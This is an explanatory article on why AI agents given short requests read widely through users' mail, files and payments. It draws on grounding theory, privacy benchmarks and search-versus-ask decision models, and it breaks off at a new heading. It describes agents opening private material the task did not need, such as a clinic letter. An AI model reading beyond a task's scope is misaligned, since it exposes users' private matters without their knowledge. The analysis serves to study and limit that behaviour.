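# Missing common ground between users and AI agents, and why it leads agents to read widely

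## The same short request to a human assistant and to an AI agent

Common ground is what two parties each know or assume and believe the other knows or assumes too. People who have worked together for years have a lot of it, so their requests to each other can be very short. An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps by operating other software, gets requests that are just as short but usually has much less common ground with the user. It can partly make up for this by reading the user's files, mail and records. Some of that reading may have nothing to do with missing common ground, though, and much of what the agent finds is private.

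A user sends the request "Sort out my Lisbon trip" to a human assistant who has worked for them for five years, and then to an AI agent with access to their mail, calendar, files and payment records. Such agents are already on the market. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026) describes an assistant that sends emails and books travel on a person's behalf. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a feature that reads up to two years of bank and card transactions but cannot move money.

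The request doesn't include dates or a hotel. The human assistant fills such gaps from memory, but the AI agent has to search for each answer, which may not be recorded anywhere.

| What the request leaves out | What the assistant knows | What the agent would have to open |
|---|---|---|
| Which trip | The trade fair in March, not the family holiday in August | The calendar, and the mail behind the entry if the entry is only the word "Lisbon" |
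| What "sort out" covers | Flights, hotel and the expense form; the user arranges the dinners | Sent mail and folders from earlier trips |
| The usual hotel | The small one near the river, a room at the back | Old booking confirmations, or card payments from earlier stays |
| Passport details | The user renewed it last year | A scan somewhere in the files |
| Who pays | The employer, except for the extra night | Expense claims and the company's travel policy |
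| How much to spend without checking first | Roughly what the last trip cost | Possibly nothing, because nobody wrote it down |
| What is private | The extra night is for a medical appointment, and colleagues should not hear of it | The clinic's letters, which the user would want left alone |

In the last row, the human assistant can protect the appointment because the user once mentioned it, while the agent may learn of it only by coming across it. A mailbox search for "Lisbon" will return the clinic's letter along with the airline's. Fortune (2026) raised the same worry about assistants with linked accounts, which can expose personal details from correspondence and financial data from banking notifications.

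In the first months, the human assistant presumably opened plenty of mail, asked a lot of questions and booked a wrong hotel or two, but what they learned has been useful for five years. The agent may have to learn as much in ten minutes, and do it again for the next trip if nothing carries over. Skipping the reading is also risky. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers and a resort far from the meetings.

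### Agents, tool calls and the context window

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a piece of software that the model can request, such as a mailbox search or a booking form. In a tool call, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and the details to pass to it. The surrounding software, not the model, then runs the tool, and the result goes back into the conversation.

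For the Lisbon trip, the loop might start with the model receiving the user's five words and descriptions of the available tools. The model requests a calendar search for "Lisbon", and the software runs it and returns two entries, one in March and one in August. Given both entries, the model requests recent mail from the trade fair's organisers, then a search for hotel confirmations, and so on until it produces an answer or a question for the user instead of another tool call. Exploration consists of the steps that find information without changing anything, so it doesn't include booking the flight.

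All of this has to fit in the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the window as the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text the developer trained the model on. The largest windows of Anthropic's current models hold a million tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's messages and every tool result share that space.

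So at the first step, the context window contains almost nothing about this user. Unless the system has stored notes on earlier trips and loads them, the agent has no equivalent of the human assistant's five years of experience. After the first step, the agent learns mostly from tool results, and each result stays available at later steps unless the software clears it.

### Footprint and over-reading

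An agent's footprint is everything it opens or retrieves during a task, including what it never uses. The user may see very little of this. A finished itinerary for Lisbon fits on one page, while the footprint behind it could include forty emails, two years of card payments and the clinic's letter. Someone who checked only the itinerary would find nothing wrong. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) bases its audit of agents on this difference between what an agent acquires and what it discloses.

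Over-reading is opening or retrieving information that the task did not need. *PrivacyPeek* defines need strictly. It sets a minimum scope for each task, including sources, fields and time window, and an item falls within that scope only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. A task can have more than one valid minimum. For example, an agent could identify the usual hotel from one old confirmation or from one card payment, and reading the other ten confirmations would be over-reading in either case.

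*Read Less, Solve More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term more narrowly, for cases where an agent reads a whole page or file when it needed only a passage. The wider sense also covers files the agent didn't need to open at all.

Over-reading also includes reasonable searches in the wrong place. An agent that looks through two folders before it finds the passport scan in a third has over-read by two folders, even if nobody could have told it where to look. Over-reading is therefore not proof of carelessness. Liu and colleagues similarly caution that their figures for the share of a document that supports an answer do not measure how much reading it takes to find and check the supporting passage.

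People can also disagree about where the task ends. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, distinguish the scope that the user's words literally entail from the scope the user would like and the scope an organisation's rules permit. The user going to Lisbon might be pleased that the agent checked the passport's expiry date, which the request never mentioned. The employer might forbid the agent to look at payment records, however useful they would be. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the term "semantic boundary problem" for the difficulty of working out which data an ordinary-language task requires, which is especially hard when the request is to "sort out" something.

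### Facts on record, and intentions that may not be

The Lisbon request leaves out two kinds of information. The dates of the trade fair, the passport number and the name of the hotel are on record somewhere, so an assistant or agent that reads enough will find them. The spending limit, and what the user wants from this trip in particular, may be known only to the user.

Several groups make a similar distinction, with slightly different boundaries. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, divides missing details into "inferable" ones, which have left traces in the user's past activity, and "ask-only" ones, which have not. In its example, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations but has to ask for the time and the size of the party.

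*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information about the user (preferences and intent) from information about the world (records, rules and the state of a system). No database records what a traveller means by a "later" flight, but the airline's system already contains the ticket number, so asking the traveller for it wastes a question. *Improve plan mode prompt*, a set of planning instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, applies a similar distinction by telling the agent to explore first for discoverable facts and to ask early about preferences.

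These sources seem to classify the user's usual hotel differently. Because it is a preference, it seems to fall on the user's side for Li and colleagues and to be something Codex should ask about. Ning and colleagues would count it as inferable, since eleven confirmations point to it. Whether a record exists matters for explaining why agents read so much, because reading can help only if there is one.

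Even a good record shows only what the user did in the past, and the user may want something else now. Ning and colleagues build tasks around this problem. In one, a flyer who mostly took window seats has recently switched to the aisle. Similarly, if the user gave up on the Lisbon hotel after a noisy night and told only the human assistant, an agent that reads all eleven confirmations will find more evidence for a hotel the user no longer wants.

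Some preferences form only after the agent shows the user something relevant. *AcCoRD* (2026) calls these "triggered preferences". For example, a user may have no view on changing planes until they learn that the direct flight leaves at six in the morning. Before then, the agent could not find that preference by searching the user's mailbox or by asking directly.

Limits on reading are often just as undocumented. Bansal and colleagues say users should always be able to restrict the background information an agent uses, but a user who never thought about the clinic's letter will not have restricted access to it.

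An agent cannot always tell whether what the user left unsaid is in a file it has not read or was never written down. If it is looking for a spending limit that nobody recorded, the limit could always be in the next file, so the agent has no clear point at which to stop reading.

### The explanation in four links

The argument that missing common ground leads agents to read widely depends on four linked claims, and it fails if any of them is false.

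1. Users leave things out. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) has a name for the omissions that are hardest to prevent, "unknown knowns": things so obvious to the user that the user would never write them down. Someone who has stayed at the same hotel eleven times hardly thinks of its name as information.

2. The agent does not share what would fill the gap. Between the user and the assistant the same omissions do no harm, so leaving things out is not enough by itself. This claim can hold on the first trip and fail on the fifth, if the system has kept notes in between.

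3. The agent reads instead of asking or guessing. It has other options. *AgentHabit* (2026) lists several responses to missing information: the agent can ask and wait, carry on while asking, carry on with an assumption that it states or with one that it keeps quiet about, or drop the part that depends on the answer. An agent that silently books any plausible hotel near the fair has a very small footprint. Missing common ground could in principle lead to bad guesses and hardly any reading.

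4. The agent reads more than the task needed. An agent that searches for the hotel, opens one confirmation and stops has closed the gap without over-reading.

All four could be true and the explanation could still be wrong, because the agent might have read just as much with the missing context supplied. If the missing context is the cause, an agent that starts out with the dates, the hotel and the spending limit should read less than one that starts with only "Sort out my Lisbon trip", given the same tools and mailbox.

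### Rival explanations

In *OverAct*, Zhang and colleagues consider the request "check my balance", which leaves almost nothing unstated and can be answered with one lookup. An agent may still retrieve the transaction history, the savings account and the card details, and missing common ground does not explain this well.

Their own explanation is that reading is cheap compared with missing something. Let θ be the probability that the task needs a given tool call, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a call that it did need, and c⁺ the cost of making one that it did not. Leaving the call out has an expected cost of θc⁻, and making it has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺. Making the call is the cheaper choice whenever

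θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If missing a relevant item is nine times as bad as opening a needless one, the threshold is 0.1, and the agent should open anything with a better than one-in-ten chance of mattering. For the Lisbon request, that could well include the clinic's letter, which mentions the right city and week. The harm from reading the letter falls on the user, and the agent may not count that harm at all when deciding what to open.

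Zhang and colleagues present this as a way of organising observations and do not claim to have verified it as a mechanism inside the models. It is also hard to separate from the common-ground explanation. They infer from it that vaguer requests should lead to more excess tool use, because a vague request makes more tools look possibly relevant, but missing common ground predicts the same thing. Changing how burdensome reading is for the agent while keeping the request the same would be a cleaner test.

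Training may also lead agents to read widely. Anthropic's page on tool use says the company optimised Claude on thousands of "successful trajectories", meaning sequences of tool calls that ended well. The page mentions this to explain why Claude calls certain tools reliably, so linking it to wide reading is an inference. But if success means finishing the task, and the score doesn't count unneeded files, training does nothing to discourage opening them. The *OverAct* paper similarly criticises benchmarks for tool use, most of which measure success without penalising excess retrieval. An agent with habits from such training would read widely even if the user had explained everything.

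The cause may instead lie in tools that return more than the agent asked for. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives the example of an address-book tool that returns every contact when the agent wants one. In the Lisbon case, the agent might request a single hotel confirmation and receive the whole email thread around it, including the message in which the user tells a friend about the clinic. A mail tool that returned only the confirmation would have kept that message out of the footprint, which five years of shared history would not have done.

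## What grounding theory says about short requests

When a user writes "Sort out my Lisbon trip", the words alone don't show whether the agent has understood them. People face the same problem whenever they talk. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how they solve it through grounding, the process by which two people establish together that one has understood the other. The theory explains why short requests work well between people who know each other. With some extra assumptions, it also predicts that an agent will read a lot when it gets a short request.

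### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Brennan start from a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. In their view, Alan's question was at first only a presentation, because Barbara hadn't yet understood the end of it. A complete contribution also needs an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of understanding that the speaker can rely on.

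During this process the listener can be in one of four states: not noticing that anyone spoke (state 0), noticing but not hearing properly (state 1), hearing correctly (state 2), or understanding what the speaker meant (state 3). Barbara had reached state 3 for most of the sentence but not for its last words, so she asked only about those.

Nobody understands anyone perfectly, so people aim to meet a grounding criterion, which requires both speaker and listener to believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion is higher when a small error would ruin the result. In British calls to directory enquiries, for example, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. For the Lisbon trip, the passport number has to be exactly right, while a rough idea of the user's taste in hotels may be enough.

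Clark and Brennan also argue that people want positive evidence of understanding, not just the absence of complaints. The evidence may be an "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits what came before. If the human assistant answers the Lisbon request with "The river place again, for the fair?", the user learns at once that the assistant has the right trip in mind. An agent that returns a finished booking also shows how it understood the request, but only after it has acted.

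### Least collaborative effort

Earlier accounts of conversation put the burden on the speaker, who was supposed to find brief wording that the listener would understand straight away. Clark and Brennan give three reasons why people often don't do this:

- **Time pressure.** Speakers start before they have planned the whole sentence. They then amend it, or let the listener finish it.
- **Errors.** Speakers misspeak and correct themselves, although more care would have prevented the mistake.
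- **Ignorance.** Speakers may not know enough about the listener to choose the right words, however hard they try. In one experiment a speaker described an abstract figure as an ice skater with two arms, in a questioning tone, to find out whether the description would do.

Clark and Brennan adopt the principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark had proposed with Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs. It holds that partners in a conversation try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. A vague phrase followed by a quick check can take less work in total than a perfect phrase. For example, "Sort out my Lisbon trip" is a sensible request to an assistant across the desk, who can quickly ask, "The one for the fair?"

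### Where common ground comes from

To choose those five words, the user has to judge what the listener already knows. In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall identify three main sources of such judgements.

Common ground can come from three sources. The first is membership of the same community. Two educated Americans can each assume that the other knows who George Washington was, provided each knows that they both belong to that community. The second is shared surroundings, as when two people sit at a table and both see the candle between them. The third is earlier talk. Once someone has mentioned buying a candle, they can refer to it as "the candle". People can also combine these sources. Someone who has heard about the candle can understand "the wick" because everyone knows that candles have wicks.

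People must assume more about each other when their evidence of common ground is weaker. For the candle on the table, each person need only assume that the other is rational and is paying attention at the same moment. For a candle they saw last week, each must also assume that the other remembers it.

A language model probably does best on the first source. It can draw on general knowledge about Lisbon, trade fairs and expense forms, much as a well-read stranger could. The human assistant's advantage comes from five years of shared surroundings and conversation.

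The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gives the idea a formal structure. In the simplest case, as Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines it, a proposition φ is common ground when it is common belief: everyone believes φ, everyone believes that everyone believes φ, and so on. What a speaker presupposes is whatever that speaker believes to be common belief. Write C for common belief, and B with a subscript for what the user or the agent believes. Then

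Cφ holds if and only if B_user(Cφ) and B_agent(Cφ) both hold.

A proposition is common belief only if each party takes it to be. If the two parties presuppose different things, at least one of them has a false belief. For example, a user may think the agent already knows about the trade fair when it doesn't.

Sometimes the listener can fill a gap from the wording alone. If Alice says she has to pick up her sister at the airport, a listener who had never heard of the sister will normally accept that she has one. Philosophers call this accommodation. Similarly, the agent can infer from "my Lisbon trip" that there is a trip, but not when it is.

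### What changes when the user types a request and leaves

Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that affect grounding. A conversation across a desk has the first six in the table below, while a typed request whose author then leaves has only the last two, the same two they list for email.

| Feature of the medium | Assistant across the desk | User who types and leaves |
|---|---|---|
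| Copresence: both are in the same surroundings | Yes | No |
| Visibility: they can see each other | Yes | No |
| Audibility: they communicate by speaking | Yes | No |
| Cotemporality: messages arrive as the sender produces them | Yes | Only from user to agent; the user may see a reply hours later |
| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | Yes | No |
| Sequentiality: nothing else comes between the turns | Yes | No, because the user does other things in between |
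| Reviewability: the recipient can go back over a message | No | Yes |
| Revisability: the sender can revise a message privately before sending it | No | Yes |

These features matter because they change the costs of grounding. Seven of the eleven costs Clark and Brennan describe apply most directly to the Lisbon request.

Grounding theory calls the speaker's effort in putting a message together a formulation cost. To write down everything the assistant knows about the trip, the user would need most of a page, and would first have to notice that each item needed saying. The addressee's effort in interpreting the message is an understanding cost, and this effort increases when clues about the context are missing. A short request therefore moves work from the user to the agent.

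Both parties bear the other five costs. Start-up costs, those of getting someone's attention, are low across a desk but much higher when a question waits in a notification until the evening. Speaker change costs are also high in email, where handing over the turn is almost like starting a new conversation. Delay costs, by contrast, nearly vanish. In live conversation a long pause suggests that something has gone wrong, but a user who has left won't notice whether the agent read for ten seconds or ten minutes before replying.

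Fault costs come from making mistakes, and one mistake tends to cause others. If the agent picks the wrong week, it will also book the wrong flight and hotel. Repair costs come from correcting mistakes, and they become very high when replies take hours and the speaker relies on the other person to point out the problem.

Short requests are difficult for the theory to explain, because these costs seem to imply that a user who is about to leave should write more. Clark and Brennan expect people to word their messages more carefully when misunderstandings are hard to repair, and to fit more into each turn when it is hard to change speakers. They cite a study by Philip Cohen in which tutors explained how to assemble a pump. On the telephone, tutors first got the student to identify a part and then said what to do with it, while at a keyboard they put both steps into one instruction.

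İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) say in *Dialogue is the Plan* that people often leave information out when misunderstandings are easy to repair and they have enough common ground. Neither condition holds for someone who types five words to a new agent and then goes into a meeting.

So the principle of least collaborative effort can't fully explain why users send agents short requests. Users may be carrying over a habit from working with human assistants, or they may not notice what they have left out. They may also expect the agent to look things up, so that writing a detailed request would seem like wasted effort. Users are counting on the agent to read only in this last case.

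### Why the theory predicts reading

An agent that receives a short request can ask, guess or read. A question has start-up and speaker change costs, and the user has to understand and answer it. A guess takes no effort from the user at first, but may lead to a mistake that they discover late. Reading also takes no effort from the user, and makes a mistake less likely if the answer is on record.

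The principle concerns the work of both partners, though. A human assistant might need half an hour to read eleven old confirmations, so a ten-second question would usually be better. An agent's reading uses computing time, which somebody pays for, but neither party experiences it as effort. Almost all the remaining effort is the user's, which favours reading over asking.

Clark and Brennan's eleven costs of communicating also leave out the harm done when a listener learns something the speaker would rather have kept private. An agent that minimised only these costs would have no reason to avoid reading the clinic's letter.

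The prediction also assumes that a language model's developers have trained or instructed it to spare the user effort. Clark and Brennan's principle describes people, who dislike unnecessary work, and a model may have no such dislike.

At least some researchers recommend designs of this kind. Bansal and colleagues discuss a user who asks a research assistant for the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name many authors may share. Because asking which one could overburden the user, they suggest the agent could pick the Peter Clark in the user's discipline, or the one the user has cited before. To know whom the user has cited, the agent would have to look through the user's papers or some record of them.

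An experiment could test the prediction by giving an agent the same request and mailbox and changing only whether the user stays in a live chat or leaves. Questions are less disruptive when the user is present, so the agent should ask more and read less. *OverAct* doesn't predict this by itself, because it compares only making a tool call with leaving it out. If the agent read just as much in both cases, the burden of interrupting the user would be a poor explanation for its reading.

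### What reading doesn't establish

When an agent learns something by reading, the user doesn't automatically know that the agent has learned it. Clark and Marshall give a parallel example. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of a newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is showing that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*, and Bob circles the correction. Ann later sees the correction and Bob's circle, but she realises that Bob can't know she has seen them. If she now asks whether he has ever seen the film showing tonight, he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, even though both of them know the right film and Ann knows that Bob knows it.

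An agent that has read the hotel confirmations without telling the user is in Ann's position. Both now know the usual hotel, and the agent can tell from the confirmations that the user knows it. But the user doesn't know that the agent has found it, so the hotel is not yet common ground. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes common ground as a property of a set of people, not of an individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with a marble in someone's pocket, which becomes common ground only once the owner reveals it.

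On the next trip, the user won't know whether "the usual place" is enough and may spell everything out again. Nothing prompts them to mention the noisy night that put them off the hotel, either. The clinic's letter creates a worse problem, because the user can't ask the agent to keep the appointment private if they don't know it has found out.

Clark and Marshall's theory allows an exception. You can ask someone to pass the salt before they have noticed it, because you can expect them to look and find it. In the same way, a user who has connected a mailbox and asks for "my usual hotel" may reasonably rely on the agent to read the mailbox and find eleven confirmations from one hotel.

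However, this exception applies only when the speaker has good reason to believe that the listener can easily work out exactly which thing they mean. "My Lisbon trip" doesn't meet this condition if the calendar has two Lisbon entries and nothing else shows which one the user means. The exception doesn't cover the clinic's letter at all, because the user never meant to refer to it.

### Showing the user what the agent understood

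Information that an agent finds can become common ground if the agent presents it and the user accepts it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe the same step between people, who add an understanding to their shared knowledge when both accept that the listener has understood appropriately. In the Lisbon example, the agent could write that it took the request to mean the March fair and the hotel near the river. If the user replies "yes", that interpretation becomes common ground.

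If the user doesn't reply, the agent can't tell whether they agreed, disagreed or never opened the message. In Stalnaker's model case of something becoming common belief, two people are in a room when the power fails, and each sees the lights go out and knows that the other does too. A message to someone who has left is much weaker evidence of common belief. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding* (Jokinen and Traum, 2026) uses a scale that separates such cases. Material counts as "unknown" if nobody has introduced it into the conversation, "unacknowledged" if it got no response, and agreed if the other party confirmed it. A hotel that the agent found but never mentioned would seem to belong at the bottom of that scale, unless both sides already assume it.

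This problem predates language models. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan (1998) describes a user who copies two reports into what he thinks is a folder called "public". No such folder exists, so the computer creates a file of that name and then overwrites it with the second report. After each command, it shows only a prompt for the next one. Both commands were valid, so the computer had no error to report, and only the user could have noticed the problem. Brennan concludes that the user must do most of the work of keeping such exchanges on track.

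Brennan proposes that the system show how far it has got with a command. Brennan and Eric Hulteen extended the listener's four states to eight for software that acts on a user's behalf: not attending, attending, receiving, recognising, interpreting, intending, acting and reporting. Feedback at every state would be tedious, so the system should report the first state it fails to complete. It should also ask for confirmation before acting on a risky command. For example, a system that mishears "read" as "delete" should check before it deletes any mail.

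This scheme fits the Lisbon booking well, since the agent could confirm the trip and the hotel before it pays. It fits the agent's reading less well, because Brennan treats interpretation as a stage before any risk arises, while an agent may open forty emails just to work out what the request means. By the time it asks "The March fair?", it may already have read the clinic's letter. To keep the appointment private, the agent would have to check with the user before it searched.

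İnan and colleagues want to build conversation into the agent's planning. They imagine two agents arranging a meeting. One tells the other to schedule it for 2 PM, the other confirms, and neither checks whether they are in the same time zone. The meeting will fail even though each agent has done its task.

İnan and colleagues argue that agents commonly treat conversation as a way to receive instructions and report results, when it should be part of how they form the plan. An agent should be able to choose a clarifying question just as it chooses a tool call. Its memory should separate what it has privately inferred from what others have accepted, so that it could act on "the user seems to prefer the river hotel" without treating it as settled. In this position paper, they argue from theory and earlier findings and don't test an agent built this way.

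### Objections

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson object that people could never establish mutual knowledge. Ann would have to check that Bob knows the film, that Bob knows she knows it, and so on without end, all in the second or two it takes to speak. *Multiple Perspectives Theory* recounts that critics raised this problem early on, and Clark and Marshall built their paper around it. They answer that people rely on shortcuts. When two people can see each other looking at the same candle, that one fact justifies every further step, so neither has to check them one by one.

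The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also rejects the assumption that people must check the steps one by one, but it describes as doubtful the idea that anyone could hold infinitely many beliefs. One solution, which it traces to the philosopher David Lewis, is that people have reason to form an endless series of beliefs but form only the first few.

The dispute makes little difference to the argument about agents. Even a definition of mutual belief that stops after a few levels requires both parties to believe that they both believe the fact. An agent that reads without reporting back doesn't meet this requirement, because the user doesn't know what it has found.

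In *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997), Boaz Keysar argues that many experiments don't show an effect of common ground, because a simpler theory can explain the results. People may use whatever information they have, whether or not their partner shares it. A proper test has to keep the information the same and vary only whether it is common ground.

By that standard, an experiment that gives an agent a file of user preferences and finds that it reads less shows only that missing information led it to read. To show an effect of common ground, the experiment would have to give the agent the same facts in both conditions and vary only whether the user knows it has them. Agents could therefore read because they lack information even if mutual belief played no part in their behaviour. Mutual belief would still matter for the user, who can't correct or restrict information they don't know the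 agent has.

Keysar and colleagues have also reported experiments in which people start from their own viewpoint and only then adjust for their partner's. Clark and Marshall can accept some of this, since they allow that speakers sometimes guess what a listener knows and correct themselves when the listener looks puzzled. That works if the correction comes within seconds, but a user who has left won't see any puzzlement. Keysar's view may explain short requests to agents better than least collaborative effort does, because the user may never have considered what the agent knew.

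It is also doubtful whether "mutual belief" makes sense for a language model. Brennan uses "common ground" only for people, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge, and uses "shared context" when writing about computers. Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" for agents, but they mean only that the two sides are aligned for practical purposes, not that agents understand as people do. They credit this usage to Brennan, whose chapter explicitly avoids it.

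Jokinen and Traum's lecture gives two opposite answers to whether language models can manage grounding. The first is that they don't do it at all. The second is more hopeful but relies partly on extra software, such as a separate record of what the parties have established.

Another approach defines common ground by commitments instead of beliefs. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one party has a commitment to another only if the other accepts it, so something the agent has read but never mentioned would not count as common ground. This avoids the question of whether a model has beliefs, but raises the question of who is committed. If an agent promises to keep an appointment private and then puts it in a shared calendar, the user might hold the company that runs the agent responsible, but could hardly hold the model responsible.

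None of these doubts affects the main limit of reading, because the missing belief there is the user's.

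## A model of when to search and when to ask

Grounding theory suggests why an agent might read instead of asking, but not how much it should read first. Suppose the agent has settled everything about the Lisbon trip except the spending limit, which the travel policy didn't mention. It could look through old expense claims next, or ask the user, who may not see the question until the evening. We can calculate which option is better if we estimate the time and effort each would take and the probability that it would reveal the limit.

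### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The approach goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which deals with systems where either the user or the software can take the lead. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

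LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the appointment, then

expected utility of acting = *p* × (utility if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if not wanted),

and the same formula applies to asking and to doing nothing. As an invented example, let a wanted appointment be worth 1 and an unwanted one 0. Doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wanted the appointment and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 or 0.6. The system should then do nothing when *p* is below one third, act when it is above three quarters, and ask in between. These thresholds move with the situation. Horvitz notes, for example, that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts.

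*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. Its agent weighs what it expects to gain from an answer against the mental effort the question requires from the user. In four kinds of task, including flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules. But both systems choose only between asking and going ahead, and neither has the option of opening another folder first.

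### Searching for one missing answer

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) adds the option of asking the user. The agent in its model lacks one piece of information, which may or may not be in the user's records. In each period, the agent can either search once or do one unit of other work. It can also send the user a question, which stays pending until the user answers or the agent finds the answer and withdraws the question.

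| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the answer is in the records | 0.6 |
| α | Chance that one search finds it, if it is there | 0.5 |
| *c* | Cost of one search | 0.1 |
| *w* | Cost of delay for each period the task is unfinished | 1 |
| *a* | Chance that the user is available in a given period | 0.5 |
| κ | Cost of sending a question, which interrupts the user | Several values |
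| η | Cost of the user's time in answering | 1 |

Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there. After *k* failures, either nobody ever recorded it, which had probability 1 − *p* at the start, or it is there and the agent has missed it *k* times, which had probability *p*(1 − α)ᵏ. The chance that the next search succeeds is therefore

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

Now suppose the agent has no other work left and its question is pending. A successful search would save the user the cost of answering, η. It would also save the wait for the user, which lasts 1/*a* periods on average and costs *w* per period. So while the user is away, the agent should keep searching as long as

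q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

The cost of sending the question, κ, doesn't appear because the agent has already sent the question. The table shows the left-hand side for the paper's example and for a user who is available in only one period out of ten. The last column is this reference's own calculation.

| Failed searches so far | Chance the next one succeeds | Expected benefit if *a* = 0.5 | Expected benefit if *a* = 0.1 |
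|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.90 | 3.30 |
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.64 | 2.36 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

A search costs 0.1, so in the paper's example the agent stops after five failures. With the mostly absent user it stops after seven.

The user's absence also makes the agent more likely to reach its limit. If nobody wrote the spending limit down, only the user can end the search early. The chance that the user stays away for five periods in a row is about 3% when *a* is 0.5, and for seven periods it is about 48% when *a* is 0.1.

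The user's absence matters only because delay is harmful. If the trip is months away and *w* is close to zero, the benefit of a search shrinks to about q(k) × η, and the agent should stop after three failures, however rarely the user appears. In this example, a poor search tool has a larger effect than an absent user. If α is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the agent should continue until ten searches have failed. Both results are this reference's own calculations.

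κ also affects how long the agent should search before it first asks. Wang and colleagues calculate that it should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60. So the more the agent's designers want to avoid interrupting the user, the more the agent will read before asking.

### Adding a cost for exposure

In this model, *c* covers computing and tool use, and κ and η cover the demands on the user. Like Clark and Brennan's costs, these three terms leave out the harm of opening the clinic's letter.

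One remedy is to add an exposure cost to each search. With an illustrative value of 0.3, a search costs 0.4 in total, and in the paper's example the agent stops after three failures instead of five. With the mostly absent user, it stops after five instead of seven. The exposure cost also raises the value of κ below which the agent should ask before searching at all, from about 1.6 to about 2.4. These figures are this reference's own calculations, and the value of 0.3 is not based on any measurement.

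Some evidence suggests that such a cost belongs in the model. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete requests, agents exposed sensitive data most often when the request left out a constraint, and in those cases they almost always took a final action.

A model that subtracts the same amount for every search is probably too simple. In *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, Krause and Horvitz (2010) studied how much personal information a search engine should use. They argue that each extra item helps less than the one before and harms privacy more. Learning a searcher's gender reveals almost nothing if a billion people could have typed the query, but can identify them if only two could have. Using search logs from 9,523 volunteers, they found that a small set of attributes gave most of the benefit with little loss of privacy.

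Their main measure of harm is how easily someone could identify the user, which fits a personal agent badly because it already knows whose mailbox it is reading. They also account separately for how sensitive people consider each item, which fits the clinic's letter better. In their survey of 1,451 people, distributed within Microsoft, respondents rated an interest in health websites as more sensitive than an interest in news. By the same logic, searching a folder of airline receipts should count as less harmful than searching the whole mailbox for "Lisbon", but the agent would have to estimate that difference before it opened anything.

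### Why an agent with other work should ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that having more other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask the user. In their Theorem 2, they assume that a single search settles whether the answer is on record (α = 1), and they compare two tasks that differ only in whether one unit of other work remains.

This reference's calculations use *w* = κ = η = 1, *c* = 0.1, *a* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.5. If the agent has nothing else to do, the expected cost is 3.10 for searching first and 3.30 for asking first. If one unit of work remains, asking first has the lower expected cost, at 3.55 compared with 3.60 for searching first.

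An agent can work while it waits for the user, but it can't work and search in the same period, so having other work left can make it better to ask first. For the Lisbon trip, an agent that still has to compare flights should ask about the spending limit first and compare them while it waits. If it has already compared the flights, it should check the records first. The remaining work changes the best first step for any *p* between 0.42 and 0.525. At *p* = 0.5, asking first instead of searching first raises the chance that the user has to answer from 50% to 75%, and halves the expected number of searches.

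This result depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. In some systems, asking hands the task over to the user and the agent stops searching. The agent then puts off asking because it would lose the chance to find the answer itself. In the same example, an agent that can't withdraw its question should search first, at a cost of 3.60. If it can withdraw the question, asking first has a cost of 3.55. Asking first saves the user time on the task but brings more questions, so an agent that rarely asks isn't necessarily using the user's attention well.

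When the agent could search repeatedly, one more unit of work still raised the expected number of answers from the user in at least 88% of the cases tested. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every case, and in 19% to 40% of cases it also raised the number of answers.

### Several agents sharing one user

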